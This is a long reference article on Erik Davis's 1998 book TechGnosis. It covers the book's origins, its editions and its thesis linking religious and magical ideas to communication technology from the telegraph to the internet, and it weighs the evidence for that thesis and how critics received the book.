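# Erik Davis's "TechGnosis" (1998): Its Thesis, Argument and Reception

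## The book and what it claims

*TechGnosis: Myth, Magic, and Mysticism in the Age of Information* is a 1998 book by the American critic Erik Davis about the religious and magical ideas that people have attached to communication technology, from the invention of writing to the internet. The title joins "technology" to *gnosis*, a Greek word for knowledge, and refers to the mystical hopes and fears that surround information machines. During the 1990s Davis covered music, television and technology for the Village Voice, a New York weekly, and also wrote for the technology magazine Wired. He wrote the book as a journalist and received his doctorate in religion from Rice University in 2015, according to his CV.

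### From essay to book

The idea goes back to Davis's student years at Yale, where he wrote a thesis on Philip K. Dick, a science-fiction novelist interested in religious revelation amid faked realities and garbled signals. Davis told Roy Christopher, in *Erik Davis*, that he was studying media theory at the same time and began to look at his own surroundings in that light. *Techgnosis Afterword* (Davis, 2015) describes a later turning point at the Cyberthon, a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1990s, where he tried virtual-reality gear and met William Gibson, the novelist who coined the word "cyberspace".

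Davis first set out the material at length in an essay, "Techgnosis, Magic, Memory, and the Angels of Information". The heading on an online copy, Davis (1993), *Techgnosis*, places it in the Fall 1993 issue of the South Atlantic Quarterly, an academic journal. It then appeared in Duke University Press's *Flame Wars* (1994), the expanded book version of that issue. In the text on his own website, *Techgnosis* (1994), Davis compares Gibson's cyberspace with the art of memory, a technique that ancient orators, and later Renaissance magicians, used to store facts in the rooms of an imagined building and recover them by mentally walking through it. He says he is looking for resonances between past and present, not trying to trace lines of influence.

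Davis then reported *TechnoPagans* (1995) for Wired, profiling people who practise modern Pagan religion and work with computers. His main subject was Mark Pesce, who created VRML, a standard for three-dimensional spaces on the Web. Shortly before Halloween, Pesce held a ritual in San Francisco in which four networked PCs replaced the symbols of the four elements normally found in a Pagan circle. Each screen showed a different view of the same virtual altar. Davis joined the dancing, and in the article he describes himself as a longtime participant-observer among Pagans. That background is relevant to his later decision not to say whether such beliefs are true.

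Harmony Books published *TechGnosis* in 1998. Davis's CV lists two later editions, from the British publisher Serpent's Tail in 2004 and from North Atlantic Books in 2015. However, an earlier British edition almost certainly came out by the summer of 2000, and probably in 1999. Davis discussed his British reviews in September 2000 in *Erik Davis* (2000), a public discussion that Linda Castellani introduced on the Well, an early online community. In *techgnosis* (2017), Simon Reynolds reposted the Guardian review he had written in the year the book came out, and gave the publisher as Serpent's Tail. Davis's *Techgnostic Times* (2023), an essay on the book's twenty-fifth anniversary, calls the 2004 version a "reissue".

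The 2004 edition appears to have an afterword, "Beyond the boom", which is in the contents list in Neural's *TechGnosis*, a catalogue entry for a 2005 British printing. The 2015 edition adds a second afterword and a foreword by the writer Eugene Thacker. Davis also revised the main text for the 2015 edition, cutting slang and references to 1990s pop culture. He had written the original in what he called "the shadow of millennium", so he changed it to look beyond 2000 and also beyond 2012, another popular date for doomsday. He did not try to cover smartphones or social media. The earlier text is a better test of what Davis foresaw, because he revised the 2015 version with some hindsight.

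The book's eleven chapters are in only roughly chronological order. "Imagining Technologies" starts with the Greek god Hermes, the engineers of ancient Alexandria and the invention of writing, and "The Alchemical Fire" covers electricity, the telegraph and the telephone. In "The Gnostic Infonaut", Davis discusses the ancient Gnostics alongside the information theory of the 1940s. "Techgnosis, American-Style" goes from Freemasons and the frontier to internet libertarians, and "The Spiritual Cyborg" covers the teachings of the mystic G. I. Gurdjieff and early Scientology, both of which treated the self as something to reprogram. "A Most Enchanting Machine" is about hackers, psychedelic computer culture and technopagans, and "Cyberspace: The Virtual Craft" covers Gibson, memory palaces and computer games. "The Alien Call" is about UFO religion, "Datapocalypse" about prophecies of the end, and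 "Third Mind from the Sun" about the dream of a single planetary mind. In "The Path Is a Network", Davis asks what spiritual life might suit a networked world. The blog review *TechGnosis* (2013) criticizes him for jumping around, but adds that he admits near the end to having done so on purpose.

### The religious vocabulary

Gnosticism is a modern name for a group of movements from the early Christian era. Their followers held that a flawed material world imprisons the soul and that knowledge can free it. In the version Davis gives in the 1994 essay, an ignorant and often malevolent maker, the demiurge, rules the world. The true God is far away, and each person carries a buried spark that can awaken to that God's call. This awakening is gnosis, a direct knowledge that saves, as opposed to faith or obedience. Davis, whose interests include databases, stresses that seekers expected to learn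 about the cosmos as well as to feel at one with it. According to one ancient treatise, whoever grasps all times, places and quantities in a single thought will comprehend God.

That treatise belongs to the hermetic tradition of magic, alchemy and hidden correspondences, which grew out of writings ascribed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary sage who combines Hermes with the Egyptian god Thoth. The tradition's best-known maxim, "As above, so below", means that patterns in the heavens correspond to patterns on earth, so a magician who uses the right symbol can affect what it stands for. Pesce told Davis that data works this way too, because a single icon can call up a whole set of ideas.

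Millenarians expect a sudden, total transformation of the world, as in Christian hopes for the thousand-year kingdom. Davis's example is evangelicals who read in Matthew 24:14 that the end will come once the gospel has reached every nation, and conclude that broadcasting brings the end closer. Spiritualism is a nineteenth-century movement whose followers believed they communicated with the dead through mediums. Reynolds mentions that its leading periodical was called *The Spiritual Telegraph*.

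### Ancient Gnosticism and the gnostic impulse

Davis uses the ancient Gnostics as a pattern, taking from them a handful of traits, above all the urge to escape the limits of the body through an all-knowing mind. To these he adds a thirst for information and a wish to perfect the bodiless self by engineering. People can fit this pattern without having read a Gnostic text. The Extropians, a transhumanist group of the late 1980s and 1990s that hoped to overcome death through technology, fit it because they planned to leave the body for machines. Davis concedes that hermetic scholars and occult traditionalists would call any likeness between Gnostic religion and computer culture an infantile parody, but he answers that the authenticity of spiritual ideas "does not really concern me here". Laetus in Praesens' *TechGnosis* (2007) reproduces this passage with its page numbers.

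This makes "gnostic" a very broad term. In the 1994 essay, Davis distinguishes an "optimist" gnosis, which treats the world as a map of the divine that is worth studying, from a "pessimist" gnosis, which treats the world as a trap. Someone who sees God's handiwork in the global network is close to the optimists, and an Extropian who wants to escape the body is close to the pessimists. Calling both of them gnostic hides that they want nearly opposite things. Davis acknowledges the problem on his *Techgnosis* site (2020), in introducing a later paper on the archons, the hostile rulers of Gnostic myth. He grants that some scholars will find his usage too loose to be of value, since he is describing a type and not a particular sect or text.

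Davis mostly explains the pattern's appearance in both late antiquity and California as the return of an impulse that is part of human nature. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *TechGnosis* took him to be arguing instead that a kind of gnostic mysticism had survived, "carried over" from the early Christian movement, which would require a chain of texts and people. On the Well, Davis said that he believed in such a deep structure more than the media historian Jeffrey Sconce did, though he accepted Sconce's point that a historian has to show how these fantasies change with the times, not just that they recur. Because the recurrence view doesn't require a chain of transmission, it is harder to refute or support than the survival view.

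### Three claims under one slogan

Reviewers most readily quote the phrase "magic is technology's unconscious". Reynolds uses it to explain the book's core assertion, and UnHerd's *pagan gods rule the digital age* (2023) treats it as a maxim from which everything else follows. It appears at the end of the first chapter, on pages 47 and 48 according to the page references in Laetus in Praesens. Davis is drawing there on Ioan Couliano, a historian of religion, who held that modern science took over part of the magicians' programme and pursued their goals by technical means. Davis adds the Freudian idea that the old aims became unconscious but continued to have an effect. The phrase thus combines a historical claim, that magicians wanted these things before engineers built them, with a psychological one, that the wish is still active in people who would never call it magic.

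Davis put the historical part of his thesis most strongly in an interview with R.U. Sirius (1998), *The god of the information age is a trickster*, in Salon: "Modern technology is built on premodern dreams." His examples were Christian hopes for the New Jerusalem and old ideas of electricity as a life force. Two years later, when an interviewer on the Well asked for the book's central thesis, Davis said that the book was a network of related themes and images and that he had always had trouble with the question. But he said the argument "boils down to" the assertion that technology has not squelched the kinds of thought that people associate with myth, magic and religion. Eight days later, in the same discussion, he said that new media open up new "spaces" and that people first project their hopes and fears onto them.

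One could accept any of these three claims and reject the others. This reference labels them the persistence claim, the projection claim and the inspiration claim, terms Davis does not use.

Davis claims that modern technology has not displaced religious and magical thinking. To explain why, he draws on Bruno Latour, a French scholar of science, both in the book and in a 1996 talk, Davis (1997), *Technoculture and the Religious Imagination*. Latour held that modern Europeans divided the world into nature, which science describes, and culture, which people create, while earlier societies made no such division. Davis gives the example of a traditional Inuit hunter, for whom a polar bear is meat and fur but also a figure in a sacred order. Modern societies deny that they have such mixed objects, yet produce more of them than any society before, and Davis thinks the division between nature and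 culture is now breaking down as a result. On this account, computer mysticism arises from present conditions, whereas critics had seen it as a leftover from the past.

The evidence needed for the persistence claim depends on how strong the claim is. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that technology doesn't drive religion out wherever it goes. A stronger claim needs figures over time, for ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. In the Wired article, Davis cites a survey from 1985 in which the journalist and witch Margot Adler found an "amazingly" high share of American Pagans in technical jobs. This shows how many Pagans work with computers, but testing the claim requires knowing what share of people who work with computers hold such beliefs and whether that share has fallen.

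The best evidence for the projection claim would be openly religious language that people used about a medium while it was still new. If the religion is visible only to a later critic, the critic may have put it there. Davis acknowledged this risk on the Well, where he told questioners that he had learned from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan to read machines and advertisements almost as poetic signs, and that anyone who does so is open to the charge of over-reading. Testing the claim would also require looking at inventions that stirred no religious hopes, since a historian who collects only those that did may wrongly conclude that they all did.

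The inspiration claim, that religious and magical dreams helped to bring technologies about, needs the strongest evidence because it is about causes. The dream has to come before the machine and influence what the inventor did, so a resemblance between them is not enough. In the 1994 essay Davis repeats another writer's suggestion that the rotating letter-wheels of Raymond Lull, a medieval mystic, are the occult origin of the modern computer because they anticipate the gears of Charles Babbage's calculating engine, but nothing in the comparison shows that Babbage took anything from Lull. Pesce is a better example. He told Davis that the design for his networked virtual world came to him as a vision of a web in which every part reflected every other. That vision may have shaped the software, but the very similar net of Indra in Buddhist teaching did not, because Pesce heard about it only afterwards.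 Davis has at times made a more modest claim than the "built on" he gave Salon. On his page for the 2015 edition, *Techgnosis* (2015), he writes that religious impulses have "always permeated (and sometimes inspired)" communication technology, which is easier to defend.

### Belief, and technology as a trickster

None of the three claims depends on whether the beliefs are true, and Davis decided at the outset not to spend much time on that question. When a participant on the Well told him that he never took a stand, he replied that he was more interested in how belief systems work than in whether they are right. He wanted to know, for example, what stories they favour and how they organise perception. He also thought that the preoccupation with belief was itself a Christian habit, which draws attention away from what people practise, dream and feel. He also wanted to write a book that both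 atheist critics of computer culture and New Age readers could love. In *TechGnosis*, an April 1999 interview with Ashley Crawford, he compared his method to changing camera filters. One briefly sees the world as a conspiracy theorist or a conservative Catholic does, and then changes the filter.

The policy is reasonable for a history of ideas, and it spares the reader a lot of easy debunking. Davis applies it unevenly. He suggested to Sirius that the hope of settling life's basic questions in purely scientific terms "may be the biggest myth of all", which is a judgment on at least one world view. Outside the book, on the Well, he said that he provisionally accepted the existence of an "energy body" that permeates the flesh, and wondered whether people's fear of power lines and mobile phones might come from that body's suffering.

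Davis does take a position on technology itself. The Dreamflesh review, *Techgnosis*, quotes a passage from the introduction in which he calls technology a trickster, rather than a devil, an angel or a neutral tool. Tricksters are the clever, amoral gods and animals of folklore who break rules and whose gifts tend to misfire. One of them is Hermes, the Greek god of messages, which makes him an obvious patron for a book on communication. Davis meant the trickster as an alternative to the two stock pictures of technology in the 1990s, as the road to a New Jerusalem or as Frankenstein's monster.

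The image would be absurd if taken literally, since a telephone has no intentions. The Dreamflesh reviewer thought Davis should have made it clearer that he was talking about people's relationship with their machines. Davis comes close to doing so near the end of the book, in lines quoted in the 2013 blog review. He writes that people blame technologies for problems that come from their own social arrangements, expect satisfactions from machines that no machine can give, and are then surprised by unintended consequences.

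## How the argument runs from the telegraph to the internet

Davis tells much the same story about each medium. A new device opens up a region that people cannot see or touch, such as the far end of a wire or the inside of a network. They fill it with images they already have, many of them religious, and those images affect how people understand the device and what its promoters promise. Davis states this most clearly near the end of "The Alchemical Fire", in a passage quoted by Laetus in Praesens, where he writes that the new spaces "are always mapped, on one level or another, through the imagination". He revisited much of the chapter in *Electricity, Magnets, and Vibes* (1999), an essay for the music magazine The Wire. There he adds that a technology loses its mystique once it becomes ordinary business, and people transfer their visions to a newer one.

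Davis's evidence varies from case to case. Sometimes an older idea demonstrably influenced a person or a machine, and sometimes the people involved described the technology in religious terms themselves. Often, though, Davis has only noticed a resemblance.

### Electricity and the telegraph

Davis uses the term "electromagnetic imaginary" for the mythical and animistic ideas that gathered around electricity and magnetism. He begins with the word "electricity", which he says entered English in 1650, in a translation of a treatise on healing magnets by Jan Baptist van Helmont, a Flemish physician who worked on the border between natural magic and chemistry. Early writers called electricity the "ethereal fire" or the "quintessential fire", and some identified it with the universal medicine long sought by alchemists. Alchemy's influence on the language of electricity is documented, but it is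 harder to say whether its theories were adopted too.

Davis argues that electricity carried three parts of alchemy into the modern world: a fascination with the life in bodies, a wish to turn matter into spirit, and a millenarian hope of using the earth's energies to fulfil human dreams. The physician Franz Anton Mesmer is an example of the first. In the eighteenth century he taught that healers could direct an invisible magnetic fluid running through living things, which he called animal magnetism. He thought that sound strengthened this force, so he played a glass harmonica, an instrument of rubbed glass, in his treatment rooms. A visiting doctor from Vienna suspected that its piercing tones produced many of the treatment's effects.

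Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs are probably the chapter's best case for the inspiration claim. According to a passage that Davis's interviewer quotes in the Well discussion, Galvani was looking for electricity in animal tissue when he stumbled on the principle of the battery, as Alessandro Volta soon showed. A belief about living bodies did lead to a device that later powered the telegraph. But the belief was more a hypothesis about animals than a religious dream, and Davis counts the outcome as a victory for the "mechanists" over those who believed in a special life force.

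Samuel Morse, a painter, realised in the 1830s that a current could carry messages along a wire. Congress gave him $30,000 for a line between Baltimore and Washington. The operator switched the current off and on, and a code turned the pattern of pulses into letters. Nothing in Davis's account in the Wire essay suggests that alchemy or Mesmer helped Morse design any of this. Religion came in with the first official message in 1844, "What hath God wrought", a line from the Book of Numbers. Davis finds it "strangely oracular" and hears an anxious question in it. The message is religious language about a new medium, but Americans of the 1840s might also have quoted scripture at the opening of other public works, such as a bridge.

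Four years later, in a cottage in New York State, the Fox sisters exchanged knocks with what they took to be the ghost of a murdered peddler, and Spiritualism began. Davis calls the knocks echoes of Morse's dots and dashes. That connection is his own, and people reported knocking ghosts before the telegraph existed. In 1762 crowds went to Cock Lane in London to hear one answer questions. The language Spiritualists later used is better evidence for a link to the telegraph. They called their practice a "celestial telegraph", in keeping with the title of *The Spiritual Telegraph*. Futility Closet's *Oh* (2021) quotes the American medium Andrew Jackson Davis, who said that spirits are electrically positive and the living negative, that mediums act as conductors, and that the séance and the telegraph work on "identical" principles. According to *The Spiritual Nervous System* (2012), the medium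 also proposed a magnetic cord for communicating with the dead in 1853.

Participants wrote this while the telegraph was still new, and their words support the projection claim as well as anything else in the book. They also show influence, but the telegraph influenced the religion rather than the reverse.

Thomas Watson, who built most of Alexander Graham Bell's early telephones, is Davis's most promising example for the inspiration claim. Watson was a Spiritualist and believed that spirits were helping with the telephone. However, Bell had the idea of turning the pressure of the voice into an electrical signal, and Davis does not identify any part of the apparatus that came from Watson's beliefs. Late at night, Watson used to listen to the snaps and chirps on a telephone circuit and wonder whether they came from explosions on the sun or from another planet. He noted that he never detected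 the regularity that would suggest an intelligent sender.

Radio engineers were less cautious. Nikola Tesla tentatively concluded in 1899 that he had heard one planet greeting another, and Guglielmo Marconi said in 1921 that he believed certain signals came from other civilisations. When Mars passed close to the earth on August 24, 1924, civilian and military stations voluntarily went silent so that people could listen for Martians. Some of the people who best understood the equipment held these ideas, so ignorance of how radio works cannot fully explain them.

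The millenarian strand appears in two predictions that Andrew Brown picked out of the book in his Salon review, *The ghosts in our machines* (1998). In 1846 someone, whom Brown does not name, predicted that the telegraph would bring everyone on earth into "one intellectual neighborhood", free from contamination. Brown credits the other, from 1880, to Scientific American. It predicted that the telephone would bring "a new organization of society" in which any individual, however secluded, could call any other. Neither quotation mentions God, and the second is a fair description of what telephones went on to do. Reynolds says that people hailed the telegraph as the New Jerusalem, but that is a reviewer's phrase for their optimism. The unattributed 1846 prediction can't show that such hopes helped to sell the telegraph, because a promoter raising money and a preacher would have had different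 reasons for talking this way.

### Memory palaces and typed spells

The hermetic material relies much more on resemblance. In the 1994 essay Davis compares Saint Augustine, who describes running and flying through the caverns of his own memory, with Gibson's hackers, who fly through a city made of data. Both find information by moving through an imagined place, as users of the old memory palaces did. Davis then turns to real software that researchers at Columbia University were building, which would let financial traders use a special glove to handle three-dimensional models of their portfolios. The virtual-reality company VPL was working with an actuarial firm that wanted its data to appear as trees in a forest, which reminds Davis of the trees into which Lull sorted all knowledge.

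The likeness is real, but a hermetic tradition isn't needed to explain it. People are good at remembering places, so anyone with a lot of information to arrange may think of arranging it in space. Reynolds writes that Davis "traces the origin" of today's data architectures to the memory palaces, but Davis's claim in the essay is weaker. He concedes that the temptation to compare angelic hierarchies with computer networks is "intellectually suspect", since the mathematics is so different. He mentions that Lull influenced the philosopher and mathematician Leibniz, but he doesn't trace that influence as far as a computer.

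Codes bring magic and computing closer together. The Renaissance abbot Trithemius worked on both magic and cryptography, and in the *Steganographia* he used magic to hide his cryptography. Two of its books appear to contain invocations of demons, but later scholars recognised them as encrypted texts in which the demon's name identifies the key.

Davis's other hermetic case is the computer game Adventure, which programmers at Stanford's artificial-intelligence laboratory developed in the 1970s. The player reads a description of a place and types a short command, and the program changes the scene. Programmers have what magicians hope for, words that act directly on the world, because a few typed words can set off a great many machine instructions. Concerned Netizen's *It's the same with all these authors* reproduces the passage in which Davis calls Adventure "an allegory of the machine". This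 reading has some support from players, as the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle reported that fans saw an affinity between the game's hidden rooms and the nested parts of a large program. Adventure also inspired the "wizards" of MUDs, text-based worlds that many people could enter at once over the internet.

Davis traces these games to fantasy fiction, from Conan the Barbarian and Tolkien to Dungeons & Dragons, which two American gamers devised in 1973, and he notes how similar Adventure was to Dungeons & Dragons. Magic in that game is a set of rules that players can enjoy without believing in magic. This supports the persistence claim if that claim is about magical imagery, but it is little evidence that magical belief persists. Davis disputes the distinction in the 2015 afterword, where he argues that "just fictions" is a cover story that lets modern people enjoy the uncanny, and that games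 tend to bleed into reality. They sometimes do, but he would need to show how often.

Designers also used the language of magic. Alan Kay, whom Davis quotes at the head of the 1994 essay, wrote that if a computer screen is to be like magical paper, "it is the magical part that is all important". Kay meant that a screen should do things paper can't, such as erase itself easily. His remark is evidence of how engineers talked, and perhaps of how they thought, but it doesn't make him a hermeticist. Kay also said that the main thing people want to know about software agents, which would act on their behalf, is whether they can trust them. Davis compares this with the Elizabethan magician John Dee, who questioned his angels at length in case they were devils.

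### Information as spirit

"The Gnostic Infonaut" centers on a change in the meaning of the word "information". In the theory that Claude Shannon published in the 1940s, the information in a message depends only on how improbable the message is, not on what it means. If a source sends message *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the average information per message is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. A fair coin toss yields one bit and a toss of a two-headed coin yields none, however much anyone has bet on the result. Davis argues that the idea nonetheless spread into the humanities in the 1950s and 1960s, and that society came to place enormous value on information although information "can tell us nothing about value".

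People then applied the idea to themselves. World Wide Words, a site about new vocabulary, quotes Davis saying that techgnosis becomes possible with the notion that "we are really information instead of bodies or souls". If a person is a pattern, a machine could in principle hold the same pattern, so the death of the body need not be the end. organism.earth's *All quotes from Erik Davis'* quotes him saying that this lets even the most hard-core materialists return to the ancient dream of slipping the "incorporeal spark of the self" past death. The argument also assumes that a copy of someone's pattern would be that person, not merely someone very like them. Calling the pattern a spark makes this assumption sound more natural than it is.

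The Extropians are Davis's main example. He describes them as planning for the day when technology will provide "the ultimate escape hatch" from the body and the earth, and contrasts their low opinion of the brain with the perfection they see in disembodied intelligence. Their founder, Max More, objected in *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag* (2000), which replies to a magazine column by Davis and also disputes the book. More denied that Extropians expect a paradise or preach "technological perfectionism", as he said the book claims. He wrote that both ideas belong to religious myths, whereas Extropians look forward to continual improvement with no final state. He described their philosophy as an heir to humanism.

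Max More confirms much of Davis's description. He wants to extend life indefinitely, and he expects human nature to change radically, perhaps to the point of "postbiological life". But he rejects the religious reading, so the Gnostic label is Davis's own. More's denial doesn't settle the matter, since Davis holds that such patterns are often unconscious. But if denials by the people concerned can't count against the reading, it is an interpretation rather than a finding.

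### Dick, Heaven's Gate and the controlled world

Davis previewed the book's discussion of Philip K. Dick in *Philip K. Dick's Divine Interference* (1996), posted to the mailing list nettime. In February 1974 Dick was recovering from dental surgery when a delivery woman came to his door wearing a fish-shaped necklace. She told him that early Christians had used the sign. Dick came to think that seeing it had awakened a memory of his celestial origins, which he called "the Gnostic Gnosis" in his journal. He then had visions, many of them centred on what he named VALIS, a Vast Active Living Intelligence System that sent him information, at times as a pink beam. He said one message, received while he was listening to a Beatles song, revealed that his son had a dangerous hernia, and a doctor confirmed the hernia.

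Dick worked the 1945 discovery of ancient Gnostic books at Nag Hammadi, in Egypt, into his theory of VALIS. His case therefore combines documented influence with the believer's own words, which makes it the book's strongest link between ancient Gnosticism and the information age. But Dick was only one novelist, he never decided what had happened to him, and, as Davis says, he put few computers in his work. When Davis remarks that Dick's definition of VALIS would also fit the internet, he is again arguing from resemblance.

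Dick also changed the doctrine. The ancient Gnostics thought the world was a prison because it was material, but in Dick's "Black Iron Prison" people are captive because hidden political and commercial powers control what they take to be real. This idea leads naturally to paranoia, because if the rulers produce the appearances, they also produce any evidence that there are no rulers, and nothing can count against the theory. Dick saw the danger and wrote that "Surprise is an antidote to paranoia". In his novel *A Maze of Death*, colonists on a strange planet decide that they are subjects in a military experiment. They are actually the crew of a crippled spaceship, and they programmed the illusion themselves to stay sane. Davis draws the moral that people can build such a world out of their own desires, without any conspiracy.

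Davis is more sympathetic to paranoia in the 2015 afterword, where he calls it an "arguably rational" response to mass surveillance. His historical evidence concerns mental illness. Reynolds cites a case from the book in which someone believed, within a few years of Bell's invention, that enemies were telephoning "fiendish suggestions" into his brain. People with such delusions had feared witches and incubi in medieval times, and later feared satellites and implanted chips. These cases support the claim that people project fears as well as hopes onto technology, although delusions are a poor guide to what most telephone users felt.

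Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, a UFO religion, killed themselves in March 1997, expecting to leave their bodies and board a spacecraft that they associated with the comet Hale-Bopp. Brown summarises Davis's reading in Salon: the group had translated first-century mythology into technology, and believed that hidden knowledge would take them home to the stars. The members' explicit beliefs plainly support the persistence claim. The specifically Gnostic part is less well supported because, as Brown points out, almost every religion except Christianity has taught that enlightenment means leaving the body behind.

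### The planetary mind and the end of history

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave Davis his chief image of a millenarian network. Teilhard described a noosphere, a layer of human thought that surrounds the earth as the atmosphere does, and he expected it to converge on a final unity that he called the Omega Point. The novelist Philip K. Dick borrowed the term and proposed that electronic signals had charged the noosphere until information came alive. In a sentence quoted on organism.earth, TechGnosis extends the idea to a "cybernetic superhuman organism" that may come about through the internet. Teilhard died in 1955, so it was later readers who connected his idea to the internet, which is good evidence that they projected religious ideas onto the technology. Davis does not show here that those ideas inspired the technology, since he documents Teilhard's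 influence on a novelist but not on any network engineer.

The word "singularity" now usually refers to a moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes impossible to foresee. In the 1994 essay, Davis found the word in *The Starseed Transmissions*, by the popular New Age author Ken Carey. Carey, a carpenter in rural New England, typed out the book in the 1970s and presented it as messages from beings who were both angels and extraterrestrials. They announced that history, thought and matter were about to collapse as humanity passed into the next millennium, and that the information age was preparing the way. Carey's singularity and the technical one both involve a sudden break followed by a higher form of existence, but Davis does not show that either came from the other.

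In *Inside the Collective Unconscious* (2020), he argues more generally that the modern belief in progress grew out of Christian expectations of the end and the hermetic utopias of Rosicrucians and Freemasons, and that this accounts for much of the utopian talk about computers. In support, he observes that until the end of the Renaissance even Westerners tended to put the golden age in the past. If so, belief in progress is fairly recent and people do not come to it automatically, but this does not show where the belief came from. Showing that would require naming particular thinkers and what they had read.

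### "The Spiritual Cyborg"

In most of these cases people attach a spirit to a machine, but the chapter Davis calls the most important in the book is about people who accept that they are machines and make a spiritual practice of it. He begins it with the idea that people used to look for their reflection in nature and now look for it in machines, which serve as "an interactive mirror". He also draws on Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology who used "technique" to mean all rational procedures, including bureaucratic ones. First Things' *The Archetypes in the Machine* treats Gurdjieff's teaching and Scientology as examples of technique applied to the soul.

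Broadly, Davis argues that some spiritual movements turn a sceptical scientific theory into a guide to freeing the spirit. The theory describes a human being as a mechanism that runs on habit and inherited programming, which should leave no room for spirit. Gurdjieff, unlike most religious teachers, accepted it as a description of how most people live, and concluded that a person who observes the mechanism closely enough can begin to wake up from it. Scientologists try to clear the mind of its automatic reactions by going over painful memories while a counsellor watches an electrical meter. In the afterword, Davis extends the point to the picture of people as "DNA robots", which he says some seekers have "hijacked" for mystical ends.

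This strongly supports the persistence claim, because these movements drew new material from the materialist picture itself. It doesn't support the inspiration claim, since here the science came first. The evidence is largely what the founders taught, although Davis said on the Well that a Scientologist had since persuaded him that he was wrong on a few points about Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard.

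The position Davis describes has a difficulty. If people are entirely machines, then whatever observes and reprograms the machine is also part of it, and nothing is left to set free. If something is left, the mechanical picture was incomplete and the seekers have not really accepted it. Davis answers that the scientific picture is itself a human construction, one of the stories by which people shape themselves. But an account can be both constructed and true, and he half grants this when he calls facts "very special objects" that take painstaking methods to make.

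## What reviewers and scholars made of it

*TechGnosis* got little attention in the United States when it came out. Davis had hoped for coverage in the New York Times, the New Yorker and the New Republic, but he told the Well in September 2000 that the book had not broken into that part of the press. He was much happier with its reception in Britain, where he said critics had covered it widely, "and well, and wisely", because people there had a greater liking for intellectual eccentricity. He also admitted that he only scanned reviews for their general drift, so his view of who understood him is an impression. It fits at least one British review, in the Guardian, where Reynolds wrote that the book "succeeds brilliantly" in showing how far science and spirituality depend on each other.

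By then translators were working on German, Portuguese, Italian, Greek, Hebrew and Polish versions. In *Techgnostic Times* Davis writes that the book "went mycelial" instead of viral, spreading slowly among artists, musicians, mystics and fringe scholars. Mn Artists' *Book Reviews* (2005) reviewed the 2004 reissue warmly and told readers to ignore the "terrible cover". Davis discussed the book at Harvard in 2022, and the Center for the Study of World Religions' event page, *Techgnosis Today*, calls it a "cult classic of media studies". An Argentine publisher released the first Spanish translation in 2023. Academic journals gave the book less attention at the start. Its review in Leonardo, a journal of art and science, took up a third of a page, according to the catalogue record *Techgnosis (Book Review)* (2000).

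### Too many subjects

The most common complaint was that the book tries to cover too much. Kirkus Reviews, an American trade magazine, called it a "challenging mishmash" and thought Davis had wasted space on Scientology and Heaven's Gate that he needed for the technology itself. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly found the evidence "exhausting" and Davis's position "sometimes opaque", but enjoyed the book. *Review:Techgnosis* (1999), on the technology site Slashdot, criticized the book for having too few references given its academic tone.

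John J. Reilly reviewed the book for First Things in May 1999. In the version from his own website, reposted as *The Long View*, he wrote that it "does not have much of a thesis" beyond the observation that information theory gave perennial myths another chance to appear. He nonetheless called the book excellent, found in it a "fairly cogent account of the cultural effects of information theory", and thought it most useful for explaining why libertarianism, neopaganism and paranoia were all so common online.

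Brown wrote in Salon that the book needed an aggressive edit. Most books that need one are too long and say too little, he said, but "this one is too short and says too much". He compared reading it to spending hours online and coming away with only a vague memory. But he considered Davis's refusal to impose a single vision on the material a strength. Twenty-five years later, in an otherwise admiring reappraisal in UnHerd, the novelist Rob Doyle made much the same complaint, wishing Davis had lingered on any one subject for a while. He also thought the book's cult status had made Davis "a touch self-important" in a series of overlong afterwords.

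Davis answered that the critics had mostly missed what he was doing with the language. He told the Well that he cared less about making any specific point than about using images and suggestion to convey how technology makes people feel, consciously or not. He avoided explaining how the machines work for the same reason. Some readers felt the effect he wanted. The Dreamflesh reviewer thought the style was sometimes too convoluted but usually conveyed the feel of the content.

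This is a fair reply to Kirkus on the missing technology, but a weak one to Reilly, because a writer can convey a feeling without showing that religious dreams helped to produce the telephone. The way Davis wrote the book suggests a plainer reason for the sprawl. Much of it began as magazine articles, and he described the process as sometimes "one big darned mess". The cyberspace chapter, which had the most old material, took the longest to write. "The Alchemical Fire" had the least, and was the quickest apart from the conclusion. It is also perhaps Davis's favourite, Reynolds singles it out as the best chapter, and a participant on the Well asked Davis to expand it into a book. Kirkus had advised him to develop any one chapter into a book, and the advice looks right for this chapter at least.

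### Irony and truth

Reynolds's one serious criticism is that Davis refuses to judge the beliefs he describes. Davis hopes to be "a sacred ironist or a visionary skeptic", moving between myth and modern reason without settling in either. Reynolds objects that scientists and mystics both claim to describe how reality works, and both think people can know something for certain. A postmodern ironist, who treats every assertion as provisional, is therefore a worse enemy to each of them than they are to each other.

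The argument is overstated where science is concerned. Scientists routinely treat their theories as provisional without harm. It would be harmful to think that no theory is better supported than another, but Davis does not think so. Later in the Well discussion, he said that scientific beliefs have a different status from other kinds because of peer review, instruments, repeatability and the possibility of proving them false. He called this machinery "one mighty mofo" and said he had lost interest in critics who treat it as just another belief system.

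Reynolds is more convincing on the spiritual side. Davis said that he has no real belief in qi, the vital energy of Chinese medicine, but that he knows what it feels like. Following the American writer Ken Wilber, he compared contemplation to an experiment in which doing certain things produces certain results. He expects that most people who did the exercises honestly would have experiences that match the general accounts of mystics. That is a claim about the truth, and researchers could test it. But many teachers of these practices hold that energy is actually flowing, and a sceptic can deny this while accepting that the exercises reliably produce the feeling of it. Davis declined to take a position on this because, he said, it leads to an argument about what "exists" means. When Crawford interviewed him in 1999, he spoke of a truth that "hovers beyond all our easy frameworks", which shows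 that he is not a thorough relativist but leaves unclear what he thinks the truth is.

This matters little in the historical chapters, but in the last chapter Davis recommends a way to live, and readers have good reason to ask whether the spiritual outlook he invites them to adopt is true. Kirkus found the epilogue "preachy".

Davis thought he had lost American readers by not saying where he stood. The harshest American review was written for Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, by a critic he described as a Catholic conservative. Davis recalled its best line in 2000 as the "smell of the bong" wafting through the prose, and in *Techgnostic Times* as the "stink". It is a good joke about his style, but it doesn't address his argument. Davis said he rather enjoyed the review because it was full of detail. The review in Wired, his own magazine, angered him because it gave readers no idea of what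 the book contained.

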